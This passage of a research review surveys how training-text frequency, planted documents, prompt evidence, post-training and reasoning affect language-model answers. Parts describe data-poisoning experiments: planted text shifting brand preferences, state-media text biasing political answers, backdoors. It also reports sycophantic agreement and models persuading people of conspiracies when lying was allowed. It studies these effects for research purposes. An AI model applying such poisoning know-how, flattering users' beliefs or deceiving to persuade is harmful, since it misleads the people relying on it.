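Getting 250 documents into the corpus would therefore mean trying to post comments on roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated tools. The researchers posted nothing on real websites. Their estimate doesn't account for defences that block automated comments, or measure how much propaganda existing corpora contain.

To test the effect of surviving text, Graf and colleagues trained models on web text with short planted exchanges that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. They then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a new sentence favouring that company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Without planted text, models did this a little over half the time.

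Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share of the corpus meant 20 times more planted text for the largest model than for the smallest. This makes it possible to compare the effects of the planted text's share and its amount.

| Parameters | Share of training tokens | Planted tokens, approximately | Change in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | +3.0 points |
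| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | +18.7 points |

The size of the change correlates much better with the number of planted tokens than with their share of the training data. At a share of 0.001%, the effect was almost four times as large in the bigger model. Competing text from the web would have grown with the corpus, so the support ratio should have stayed roughly constant and cannot explain the increase either. The three intermediate model sizes fit this pattern.

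But the effect levelled off at about 20 points, even when Graf and colleagues planted ten times more text. The planted text was only 40 short exchanges for each pair of companies, repeated many times, so extra copies may have taught the model little that applied to new sentences. It is also unclear how much web text favours the rival. A preference between two carmakers is probably easier to shift than a well-documented fact. After post-training, the effect in the largest model shrank to about 3 points.

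### State media in Chinese web text

Governments that control the press already shape training text on a large scale. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, for passages that overlap with media scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

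The second figure is more relevant to a question about China's leaders, but it still isn't a support ratio. Waight and colleagues measured overlap in wording and did not count how many of the other documents contradict the state's position. Some of those documents may repeat that position in different words.

Researchers tested the effect of such text by further pretraining Llama 2 13B on it. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answer to a political prompt in Chinese was more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. The effect extended to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems.

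Commercial models show a pattern that fits this influence. When the same prompt was given in Chinese and English, blinded human judges rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China's institutions and leaders in 75.3% of comparisons. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* reports that, across 38 countries, GPT-5.5's answers in the local language favoured those in power more often where the media were less free. These results are correlational and may have other explanations, since privately written text may also avoid criticism in countries with little press freedom, and post-training may differ between languages. The Llama 2 experiment is stronger evidence that the text itself can change answers.

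### What the model already holds

The same amount of new text changes a model's answers about some claims more than others. Slocum and colleagues compared 24 false claims, using multiple-choice questions to measure the probability the model gave each one before finetuning. On most of their tests, this probability explained about 60% of the variation in how strongly the model believed the claim afterward. The model's own rating of the claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, was a weaker predictor.

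Claims that start with a low probability can still shift a lot. In the informal Llama 3 experiment, scores near 0 or 1 shifted more than scores near 0.5. The score for the false baking instructions rose from 0.09 to 0.47 in the larger model, which is still just short of even odds. An implausible claim may need more text simply because its score starts lower.

Frequent exposure to a fact in earlier training does not always protect it either. Churina and colleagues found that models ended up closer to the false answer on concrete, common facts than on specialised facts or those tied to a particular date. This is surprising if a fact's resistance to change depends on how much earlier text supported it. Short, familiar answers may be easier to replace, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

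Improbable text also spreads further into unrelated answers. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. After training on a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, the model also described polluted water as vermilion. Such spillover was common when the model had given the key word a probability below about one in a thousand before training, and rare above that. The pattern appeared after only three presentations of a text.

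Sun and colleagues then rewrote the texts that had caused the most spillover, adding intermediate steps that made the key word less surprising. Spillover fell by a median of 50% to 75%, depending on the model, although the models still learned the original text. The key word's low probability therefore seems to cause the spillover and is not just a sign of it, but Sun and colleagues could not identify the mechanism.

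The order of training also matters, because a model can lose a fact when it learns others. The support ratio doesn't capture this, since it counts documents from the first and last days of training equally. In an experiment in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model learned one fact and then ten more. Afterward, it could answer questions about the first fact in only 8% to 9% of cases if the later facts were taught as repeated statements, compared with 44% to 48% if they were taught through varied examples. How the first fact had been taught made little difference. In some cases, the original statement remained more probable than before training, though the model no longer answered questions about it.

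In Souly and colleagues' experiments, further training on clean text also slowly weakened backdoors, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned documents had been distributed. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that a model's activations encode how recently it was trained on a piece of information.

Most of the experiments with false facts train the model on the new text last, which probably increases its effect. The 2,000 to 10,000 documents that changed Llama's answers might have much less effect if they were scattered through pretraining among thousands of documents that state the truth. Measuring the difference would require training the same model several times, with the same false documents at the beginning, at the end or spread throughout, and with different amounts of contradicting text.

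## What happens when text in the prompt contradicts what the model learned?

Text in the prompt can change a model's answer without any further training. Many systems depend on this. In retrieval-augmented generation, for example, a program searches for documents related to a question and puts them in the prompt before the model answers. These documents may contradict each other or what the model learned in training.

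*MillStone* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of knowledge conflict, following an earlier survey. In a context-memory conflict, the prompt contradicts what the model has stored in its weights. In an inter-context conflict, parts of the prompt contradict each other. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) lists outdated documents and deliberate misinformation among the causes. In an intra-memory conflict, the model has stored incompatible answers, and different wordings of a question bring out different ones. The two heights of Mount Bartle Frere are an example.

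Researchers can test how the amount of evidence affects a model's answers more cleanly with prompts than with training. They can choose every document in a prompt, then add, remove or reorder one and compare the same model's answers. A similar change to a training corpus would require retraining the model. What the model learned in training still affects the result, so researchers either measure its answer without documents first or ask about invented subjects.

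### A wrong document against a right answer

Wu, Wu and Zou (*ClashEval*, 2024) asked six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. They asked each question with and without a document that contained the answer, and altered the answer in some documents. For example, they multiplied drug doses by factors from 0.1 to 10, and changed the name Bob Green to Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

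| Model | Followed a wrong document when its own answer was right | Followed a right document when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |

GPT-4o and Claude Opus made equally good use of correct documents, but GPT-4o gave up a correct answer about twice as often when the document was wrong. A model can therefore learn from correct documents without being equally prone to repeat the errors in incorrect ones. Both models are now several generations old.

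All the models followed a document less often when its answer was further from the truth. The three models whose token probabilities Wu and colleagues could read also followed it less often when they gave their own answer a higher probability. Each increase of 10 percentage points in that probability lowered the rate of following the document by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Even at the steepest rate, an increase from 0 to 100% would lower it by only 45 points. Keeping whichever answer had the higher average token probability improved the accuracy of all three models.

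### How far a document should move a model

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much a document should change a belief:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(document | claim true) / P(document | claim false).

A document that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false should multiply the odds that the claim is true by four, and one that is equally likely either way should leave the odds unchanged.

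*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested models against this standard. It took true sentences that supported the correct answer and altered them in several ways. One version replaced every sentence with a conflicting one, and another kept the originals but added negations of half of them. The models gained confidence from true evidence, as they should, but departed from the Bayesian norms when the evidence was conflicting or irrelevant. With ordinary text, however, it is hard to say exactly how much a model's confidence should change, because nobody knows how likely a given false sentence would be.

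Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much of a model's initial preference survives when somebody proposes another answer. They describe the result as

ln(final odds) = w × ln(initial odds) + s,

where s is the strength of the new evidence and w is the weight of the initial preference. Bayes' rule requires w = 1. On arithmetic problems, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models.

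Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 90% and a rival 10%, then reads a document that should multiply the rival's odds by four. Under Bayes' rule, the rival rises to 31%, so the model should keep its answer. With w = 0.4, the initial preference of 90 to 10 is weakened to about 71 to 29, and the rival rises to 62%. A low w can therefore make a model abandon an answer it had good reason to keep, which may partly explain the results in *ClashEval*.

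The model's initial preference still affects its answer, though. Models were more likely to accept a proposed answer if they had already given it some probability. They adopted mistakes they were already prone to make more readily than equally wrong answers they would seldom have produced.

### Facts that change or are disputed

*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu et al., 2024) found that it is harder for a document to change a model's answer when training text supports two answers to the question. One might expect the opposite, because the model may store both answers and be less sure of either.

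They used the edit histories of Wikidata and Wikipedia to find facts that change or are disputed. Their questions covered 2,500 static facts (no recorded edits), 2,495 temporal facts (several edits) and 694 disputable facts (one editor had reversed another's change). They gave three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, a passage containing either the original answer or a substitute. The table shows how often a model changed its answer to the one in the passage.

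| Type of fact | Llama 2 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 78% | 71% | 61% |
| Temporal | 61% | 52% | 45% |
| Disputable | 64% | 63% | 60% |

The gap is large for temporal facts in every model. For disputable facts, it is clear in Llama 2 but only two points in Qwen2.

It is less certain that competing stored answers cause the resistance. Marjanović and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and measured how much their meanings varied. For temporal facts in Llama 2, this variation did not correlate with how far a passage shifted the model's answers (0.003). The number of edits to a fact did correlate with the shift (−0.27), but edits only indicate that the training text may have contained several versions of the fact. Without a passage, the models answered just 7% to 13% of the static and temporal questions correctly, so they may have stored no useful answer for many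 of these facts.

Another of their measurements suggests a different explanation. Before the model read the passage, its loss on the passage's answer was higher for temporal and disputable facts than for static ones, meaning that it assigned those answers a lower probability. Kawada and Kellis found that less probable answers are generally less persuasive, whether or not the model has stored a competing answer.

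### Do models count documents?

A search for a disputed claim usually returns several documents on each side, often in unequal numbers. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) studies this situation using GroupQA, a dataset of 1,635 yes-or-no questions and 15,058 documents from Google searches, about nine per question. Two language models labelled the documents as supporting "yes" or "no".

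In the first experiment, models answered each question before and after reading all the documents for that question. In the second, every document contradicted the model's initial answer. Naphade added either different documents or paraphrases of a single one until the answer changed or there were ten.

| Model | Agreed with the majority of documents | Changed its answer after reading them | Changed by different opposing documents | Changed by paraphrases of one |
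|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 73% | 17% | 68% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 68% | 22% | 64% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69% | 12% | 63% | 70% |
| Qwen3 32B | 70% | 10% | 67% | 74% |

Most of the agreement in the first column must have existed before the models read the documents, although it looks like a tendency to follow the majority. Qwen3 changed only 10% of its answers, so its original answers must have matched the majority's on at least 60% of the questions. This is unsurprising, since both its training text and the documents came largely from the web.

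Agreement with the majority also doesn't show whether a model's confidence matches the proportion of documents supporting an answer. A model that disagrees with the majority isn't necessarily wrong, because the labelling models rated three quarters of the documents as weak.

Naphade concludes from the second experiment that models mistake repetition for agreement. The figures may exaggerate this effect because each question had only four or five documents per side on average, so many questions probably ran out of different opposing documents long before they ran out of paraphrases. When Llama 3.1's prompt contained just one or two documents, different documents worked better than paraphrases.

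When the prompt already contained one document on each side, models changed their answers less often. In Llama 3.1, the effect of extra paraphrases also shrank faster than that of extra documents with different content, though this did not hold consistently in the smaller models. Llama 3.1 was slightly more likely, by 3.5 percentage points, to keep its initial answer when the document supporting it came first. *MillStone* summarises earlier work in which larger models favoured later evidence, so the direction of the order effect is not settled.

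In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) always gave the model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", so that the number of paragraphs on each side could not affect its answer. For each paragraph in their dataset, ConflictingQA, they calculated a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the model gave that paragraph's answer.

Relevance to the question had the clearest effect. Adding the sentence "The following text is about the question", followed by the question, raised a paragraph's win rate substantially, although it added no evidence. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral did not help, and sometimes lowered the win rate. In the training experiments by Li and colleagues, by contrast, newspaper style had more influence than the style of a novel. The studies used different texts and models, but evidently a model that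 favors formal text in training does not necessarily favor it in a prompt.

Some conflicts should not be settled by counting the passages on each side. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes outdated information and misinformation from differences of opinion and from documents that only complement each other. One question in ConflictingQA asks whether coral snakes live in Africa. One passage describes Old World species that do, and another lists places in the United States where coral snakes live, so both can be correct. If five old pages give a record that an athlete has since broken and one new page gives the current record, a good answer follows the new page.

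### Independent reports and copies

Documents are stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose each report about a yes-or-no question is right 65% of the time, and both answers are equally likely at the start. One report for "yes" multiplies its odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, and one for "no" divides them by the same number. With k independent reports for "yes" and m for "no", the odds of "yes" are

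(0.65/0.35)^(k − m).

Three reports against two therefore give "yes" a probability of 65%. But if the three reports for "yes" are copies of one original, they count as one report, so the comparison becomes one against two and the probability falls to 35%. A model that counts documents would favour "yes" in both cases.

The formula depends on the difference between the two numbers, not their ratio. With 60 independent reports against 40, the probability of "yes" is above 99.99%, while frequency matching would give 60%, the same as it would for three reports against two. So a model that reproduces the proportions of its evidence does not follow Bayes' rule, which comes much closer to following the majority when there are many independent reports of equal quality.

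Many real documents are neither copies nor fully independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026, *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*) tested intermediate cases with 2,976 artificial problems. Each problem had two sources with three reports apiece, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. They varied how strongly errors were correlated between reports from the same source. They stated all these numbers in the prompt so that the model could work out the exact answer.

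The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source should count as, and how many they did count as in Claude Haiku 5.5's answers. Claude Haiku 5.5 is a smaller Anthropic model, and it answered with its reasoning mode off.

| Correlation between reports | Correct weight of three reports | Resulting probability from an even start | Weight in Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
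| 0 (independent) | 3.00 | 86% | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% | 2.18 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 65% | 2.91 |

Haiku treated three copies almost like three independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which did use reasoning, came within 0.002 of the correct weights in both intermediate cases. GPT-6 Luna, tested without reasoning, gave the starting probability too much weight and the reports too little.

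Shao and colleagues also tried telling the models to count each source only once. This helped Haiku when the reports were copies, but made Opus and Sol less accurate when the reports were independent, because following the instruction meant ignoring good evidence.

Opus and Sol can evidently apply the norm when a prompt states how the reports depend on one another, but ordinary documents rarely include that information. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), language models labelled claims from false reports about invented people "true", "false" or "unsure". Phi4 accepted 33% of the claims after one report and 96% after three identical copies. Gemini Pro accepted 11% after one report, 59% after three copies and 100% after three differently worded reports. Different wording doesn't show that reports are independent, so even the higher acceptance of reworded reports may not be justified.

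In the experiment by Schuster and colleagues with conflicting tables, repeating a table influenced the models almost as much as adding another source. A second copy of a social media user's table shifted the models' preferences by an average of 30 percentage points under the same user's name and 34 points under another user's name. Telling the models to disregard repetition reduced the effect but did not remove it. Finetuning a small model to give the same answer with and without the repeated table, combined with an instruction to consider the sources, cut the effect by up to 79%.

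Pretraining may be one cause of this sensitivity to repetition. If a document states something twice, the rest of the document will probably be consistent with it, so a model that predicts text well should continue the text that way. None of these studies tested this explanation.

### The same text in a prompt and in training

These results do not apply directly to training text. In experiments by Mayne and colleagues, a model mostly rejected false stories when they appeared in its prompt with clear warnings, but after finetuning on the same documents it answered as if the stories were true. Finetuning can also work better than prompting, as with the biased coins in *Connecting the Dots*, which GPT-3.5 could identify only after finetuning.

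Models learn from a prompt and from training data through different mechanisms. While reading a prompt, a model can use a claim and the warning about it at the same time. Pham and colleagues point to earlier work on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of a word in the prompt and copy what followed it. A model answering from memory can't refer back to the original document. It relies on weight changes that training made to predict each document's words, and those changes may have stored a claim without its warning.

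Copied text presents a similar problem. A model reading three copies of a text in a prompt can compare them and, in principle, count them as one piece of evidence. During pretraining, copies usually appear far apart, and predicting each one lowers the loss. If a page appears a hundred times in a corpus, frequency matching gives its claims a hundred times the weight of claims on a page that appears once, even if one person wrote it.

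However, models can use text poorly even when it is in the prompt. Kawada and Kellis asked models to check proposed solutions to logic problems, then gave the models the same solutions while they were solving the problems. The models adopted 93% to 100% of the invalid solutions they had rejected when only checking them.

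## Do later training and step-by-step reasoning weaken the link with training text?

Most people use assistants rather than base models, and many assistants write out some reasoning before they answer. Post-training and reasoning can each change a model's answer about a disputed claim, even if neither adds a document for or against the claim.

### New answers from the same evidence

A base model can continue a text in many voices. Post-training can weaken the link with training text by using example answers from a careful assistant to make that voice the default. This would explain why Joshi and colleagues could make Alpaca more truthful about unrelated facts by training it on true answers to a few questions. The other voices remain available. In *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (2025), a few conspiratorial examples in the prompt made models agree strongly with statements that psychologists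 use to measure belief in conspiracies, while their answers to control items hardly changed.

Rewards for correct answers have a different effect, because they favour concentration. Take a set of questions on which a model's leading answer is right 70% of the time and its second answer is right the other 30%. If the model gives the leading answer with probability q and earns one point for each correct answer, its average score is

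0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

The score is highest at q = 1, where it is 0.7. A model with q = 0.7 scores only 0.58, although that value minimises the pretraining loss. Training on this reward therefore pushes a model from frequency matching towards majority following.

Test scoring adds to the pressure to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that most popular tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess always has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine, answering with 70% confidence has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2, so the model should decline.

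Training on rewards can also make a model's answers more accurate. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compared successive versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. The version trained on preferences made more claims that the evidence supported than the version trained only on examples, though it also refused more questions. Training on rewards then further raised the share of its claims that were supported.

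### Oak, hammer and serendipity

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, measured how often assistants give the same answer. The study gave 105 models 96 short requests, such as "Name a tree", and asked for one-word replies. Most models answered each request eight times, at a requested temperature of 1. Oak made up 95% of the trees named, and hammer made up 95% of the tools. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

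The most common answer in each category made up 63% of responses on average, with a median of 58%. Parikh compared this with a program that samples from the same set of answers in proportion to how often each word appears in several large collections of text. That program would give the most common answer only 12% of the time. The word that appears most often in text was the most common answer in only 14 categories. For example, "potato" appears more often in text than "carrot", but 92% of the 828 vegetables named were "carrot" and only 4 were "potato".

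A model that matched word frequencies would not produce these results. Neither would one that always chose the most frequent word, because another word usually received more responses. Frequency still had some influence, since more common words tended to receive more responses within a category (the average rank correlation was 0.30).

However, a word's share of all text may be the wrong comparison. The training loss depends on how often "oak" follows a request for a tree, or appears as the standard example of one, and Parikh did not count such contexts. Parikh did take about six leading answers in each category and check which one each base model gave the highest probability. That answer was the winner in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance, so pretraining had apparently already favoured these words as examples.

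Post-training then made the preference much stronger. Parikh tested saved copies of three open models after each stage of training.

| Stage | OLMo 3.1 32B, share of answers matching the winner | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B | Variety of answers in OLMo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23% | 25% | 5% | 9.1 |
| After training on examples | 54% | 37% | 22% | 2.5 |
| After training on preferences | 58% | 43% | 19% | 2.2 |
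| After training on rewards | 57% | 42% | 18% | 2.1 |

The last column converts the entropy of the answers into the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy. Most of the change came with the first stage, which is surprising if rewards are the main cause of concentration. Part of this change is an artefact, because a base model often continues a request instead of answering it. But training on examples also uses the same loss as pretraining, so the model may be matching the proportions in a new, narrower set of text.

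The word "serendipity" fits this explanation. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never chose it in 199 attempts, while the version trained on examples chose it in 27 of 198. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million examples, but in some of those a simulated tool returns random words, and it returns "serendipity" more often than any other. A few hundred examples could still be a large share of the training text about picking a word. Parikh describes the link between the examples and the model's choices as a correlation.

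Post-training does not always narrow a model's answers. Two DeepSeek models share a base model, but one gave eight identical answers in 35 categories and the other did so in only 7.

Oak and elm are both trees, so no document contradicts either answer, and a model that always answers "oak" loses no accuracy. The census therefore shows that assistants can depart greatly from word frequencies when no fact is in dispute. It does not show whether they also do so when choosing between two conflicting dates, and the closest evidence on that comes from studies of calibration.

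### Calibration before and after post-training

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Frequency matching compares the model's probabilities with its training text instead of the truth, so if 70% of the text repeats a mistake, a model that matches it will be 70% confident in that mistake. Pretraining still rewards both when the correct answers to a test are distributed like the answers in the text.

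*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports more than 650 tests of its theory that pretraining produces calibration. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers at temperature 1 and grouped those with the same meaning. They compared the largest group's share of the 50 answers with how often that group's answer was right. Base models that answered directly were almost all well calibrated, including models with less than a billion parameters. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident.

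Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and the version trained on example answers were better calibrated than the version also trained on preferences. The theory predicts this, because preference training does not use the pretraining loss. Kalai and colleagues reprint a similar comparison from OpenAI, in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning but not afterwards. However, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites an earlier analysis that attributes the loss of calibration to training on examples and on synthetic data, so researchers do not agree on which stage of post-training harms calibration.

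Post-training does not erase all information about uncertainty. The same paper summarises work in which the confidence assistants stated in words or numbers was better calibrated than their answer probabilities. An assistant that gives one date 99% of the time may still be able to report that sources disagree.

A model that can state a distribution correctly can still fail to sample from it. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small post-trained Qwen2.5 model about a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. The model could usually state such distributions correctly, but when asked to flip this coin, it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Larger models did no better across a range of distributions, and the best change to prompting or decoding removed only 19% of the error.

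They corrected much of this with a reward that depends on a group of answers. A single flip has no correct result, so the reward for an outcome x is

2 × (target probability of x − share of the other answers that were x).

If the coin should land heads 70% of the time and 60% of the other answers were heads, heads gets a reward of 0.2 and tails gets −0.2, so the model learns to produce whichever outcome is too rare. After this training, the probability of heads for the 0.5% coin fell to 4.1%. On kinds of distribution absent from this training, the typical error was still 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

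So reinforcement learning need not concentrate probability on one answer if it rewards variety. However, Arabi and colleagues always had a target to train towards because the prompt stated it. For a disputed fact, a developer would have to decide whether the target should be the proportions in the training text, the balance of expert opinion or the truth.

### Misconceptions as a test

Common misconceptions seem to offer a simple test of whether a model follows the majority view in its training text. If most people believe a false claim, and the text reflects what people believe, a model that follows the majority should repeat the claim.

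TruthfulQA, published in 2021, was an early test of this kind. It had 817 questions, and its creators have since released a corrected version with 791. One of the questions is which company makes the objectively best razor. *DISCO* (2025) notes that models often answer "Gillette", probably because of advertising slogans in their training text, when the right reply is that there is no objective answer.

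High scores on TruthfulQA are hard to interpret. According to *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), the benchmark's true answers tend to be longer and more hedged than the false ones, and a simple classifier can partly tell them apart by style. A model that has learned to hedge could therefore score well without knowing more. The questions have also been public for five years, so newer models have probably trained on discussions of them.

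In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) asked four models whether each of 50 statements from a book about popular psychology was true. One statement was that people use only 10% of their brains.

| | Statements accepted, neutral question | After reading a passage that defends the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 51% |
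| Llama 4 17B | 8% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 41% |

People in an earlier study had accepted 51% or 63% of the statements, depending on the group, so the models did not simply reproduce popular opinion. But the researchers counted every statement as false and included no true ones for comparison, so a model that tended to answer "false" would look well informed. A few statements are also debatable, such as "Psychiatric labels stigmatize and cause harm to people".

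The models wrote the passages in the last column on request. When they instead wrote and then read a passage against each myth, only GPT-4o still accepted any of the myths. The models had evidently stored material both for and against the myths.

Models accepted the most myths when the prompt began "I truly believe" and generally the fewest when it began "I'm very sceptical of". Post-training may strengthen this tendency to agree with the user. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) located attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B that carry a user's opinion into the answer. The ten strongest had more than twice as much effect in the post-trained model as in the base model, while the heads that retrieve the answer hardly changed.

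All four models in the myth study are now old. Evidence on newer models concerns what they will argue for on request, which is a different question. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that several leading models could persuade people of conspiracy theories when the instructions allowed lying, but GPT-5.2 almost always refused. A refusal shows what post-training has taught a model to do, but it is little evidence of which answer the model's training text favoured.

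### Why models might reject popular myths

Koopman and Zuccon could not determine why the models accepted so few myths. Most of the training text about these myths may contradict them. Suppose 600 people in a group of 1,000 believe a myth, but only 1% of believers write a page about it, compared with 5% of the others. The group then writes 6 supporting pages and 20 contradicting ones, a support ratio of 23%. A model trained on these pages could reject the myth by following the majority of them, even though most of the group believes it.

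Another possibility is that textbooks and encyclopedias count for more than casual remarks, as newspapers counted for more than novels in the experiments by Li and colleagues. A third possibility is post-training, which reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories in several studies cited by Kalai and colleagues.

These explanations predict different results for an open model such as OLMo. If debunking text is responsible, the base model should already reject the myths, and should reject those with lower support ratios more firmly. If post-training is responsible, the base model should accept many more myths than the assistant built from it. Until somebody counts the supporting and contradicting text and tests both the base model and the assistant, low acceptance of myths is weak evidence against majority following.

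### Repeating trusted texts

Owain Evans argues in *How do LLMs give truthful answers?* that a model answering at once has usually not weighed the evidence. It gives an answer because that answer appears in human texts, especially texts like Wikipedia that pretraining and post-training have taught it to favour. For example, GPT-3.5 answered correctly that Fermat's Last Theorem is not false, but it had certainly not checked the proof first. If a user then asks for a justification, the model may produce a good one, but that justification did not cause the original answer.

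Evans adapts a simplified picture from the researcher Andrew Trask, in which a model's answer is a weighted vote over its training documents. A document gets more weight if its text resembles the question, and post-training adds weight to the kinds of document that led to truthful answers. This extra weight can overturn a majority without any new text about either answer. Like other ways of pooling judgements, the vote can be more accurate than most of the individual writers, but it fails when nearly all of them share the same error.

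Evans calls parts of the account speculative and points out that pure voting cannot be right, because models can solve new elementary math problems without writing out any steps. They can also combine stored facts internally, such as to decide whether Eisenhower was born before Orwell, though GPT-4 struggled when two birth years were close. The results on negation are a further difficulty, because if a model learns a false story despite the warnings around it, a document that rejects a claim can in effect count as a vote for it.

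Evans's essay, written when GPT-4 and Claude 3 were leading models, predicted that developers would improve models' immediate answers by training the models on the results of their own reasoning. Parikh notes that DeepSeek has since trained a chat model on the output of one of its reasoning models. An immediate answer from such a model may come from earlier machine reasoning as well as from human text.

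### What written reasoning adds

If a model reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning is more likely to affect the answer, though Evans warns that models do not always follow it. This effect is hard to measure. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 29 open models wrote long answers a third of the time even when told to show no working. The most accurate of the 36 models they tested gained only 2.7 percentage points from a request to reason, but 16 points compared with answers cut off after a few words. Older studies may therefore understate the effect of reasoning.

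For undisputed facts, reasoning weakens the link between frequency and recall described earlier, because it helps most with rare facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested. For 25% to 33% of the facts, however, they could not reliably answer differently worded questions without reasoning. Rare facts were nearly as likely to be stored as popular ones but much less likely to be recalled. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that these models could not recall without it, with the largest gains for rare facts and reversed questions.

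Step-by-step reasoning seems to help models answer factual questions in two ways. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on one set of factual questions rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler, so extra computation helps even when the added text is meaningless. Real reasoning helped more, largely because the model first recalled related facts that led it to the answer. When the model invented some of those facts, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

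Reasoning can make answers more conventional rather than more varied or independent. In the One-Word Census, 22 of 25 models that could answer with or without reasoning gave more conventional answers with it.

Contested claims are a harder test, because a model has to choose between answers it can already recall. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate over 6,000 political claims on the six-point scale of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and scored agreement with the site's verdicts from 0 to 1. Standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3, and reasoning models did not consistently beat comparable standard ones. Where reasoning helped, it added only 0.06 on average, and one reasoning model scored 0.03 lower than its standard counterpart. Adding summaries of PolitiFact's articles raised the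 best scores to about 0.9, but the summaries included the verdicts. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones reason much better.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B judge sources, with reasoning switched on and off. In both modes, a description of sound-looking methods made the models trust a source more, but they trusted specious numbers about as much as plausible ones. If a model favours text that looks reliable, this kind of reasoning may not correct that preference.

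## How can one tell what a model believes?

A model that says to bake a cake at 450°F may only be repeating a phrase from its training text. A person who believed this was the right temperature would also set an oven to 450°F and be surprised by a recipe that called for 350°F. Frequency matching and majority following describe which answers a model gives, but an answer is only one sign of a belief.

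The cake claim is one of the false facts that Slocum and colleagues taught Llama 3.3 70B. It is useful for comparing measures of belief because most other text about baking cakes contradicts it, since cakes usually bake at about 350°F.

### Six measures of one claim

| Measure | Applied to the cake claim | What it can mistake for belief |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | Read the probability of "450" after "Bake the cake at" | A familiar number, or the habits of one kind of text |
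| Repeated sampling | Ask 30 times and count the answers of 450°F | A memorised sentence, which also comes out every time |
| Stated confidence | Ask how likely the claim is, from 0% to 100% | A learned way of talking about certainty |
| Paraphrases and negations | Reword the question, and ask whether 450°F is wrong | Several memorised wordings |
| Related questions | Ask for code to control a smart oven | Going along with something in the prompt |
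| Probe | Apply a classifier trained on other true and false statements | Any property that true statements share, such as being often repeated |

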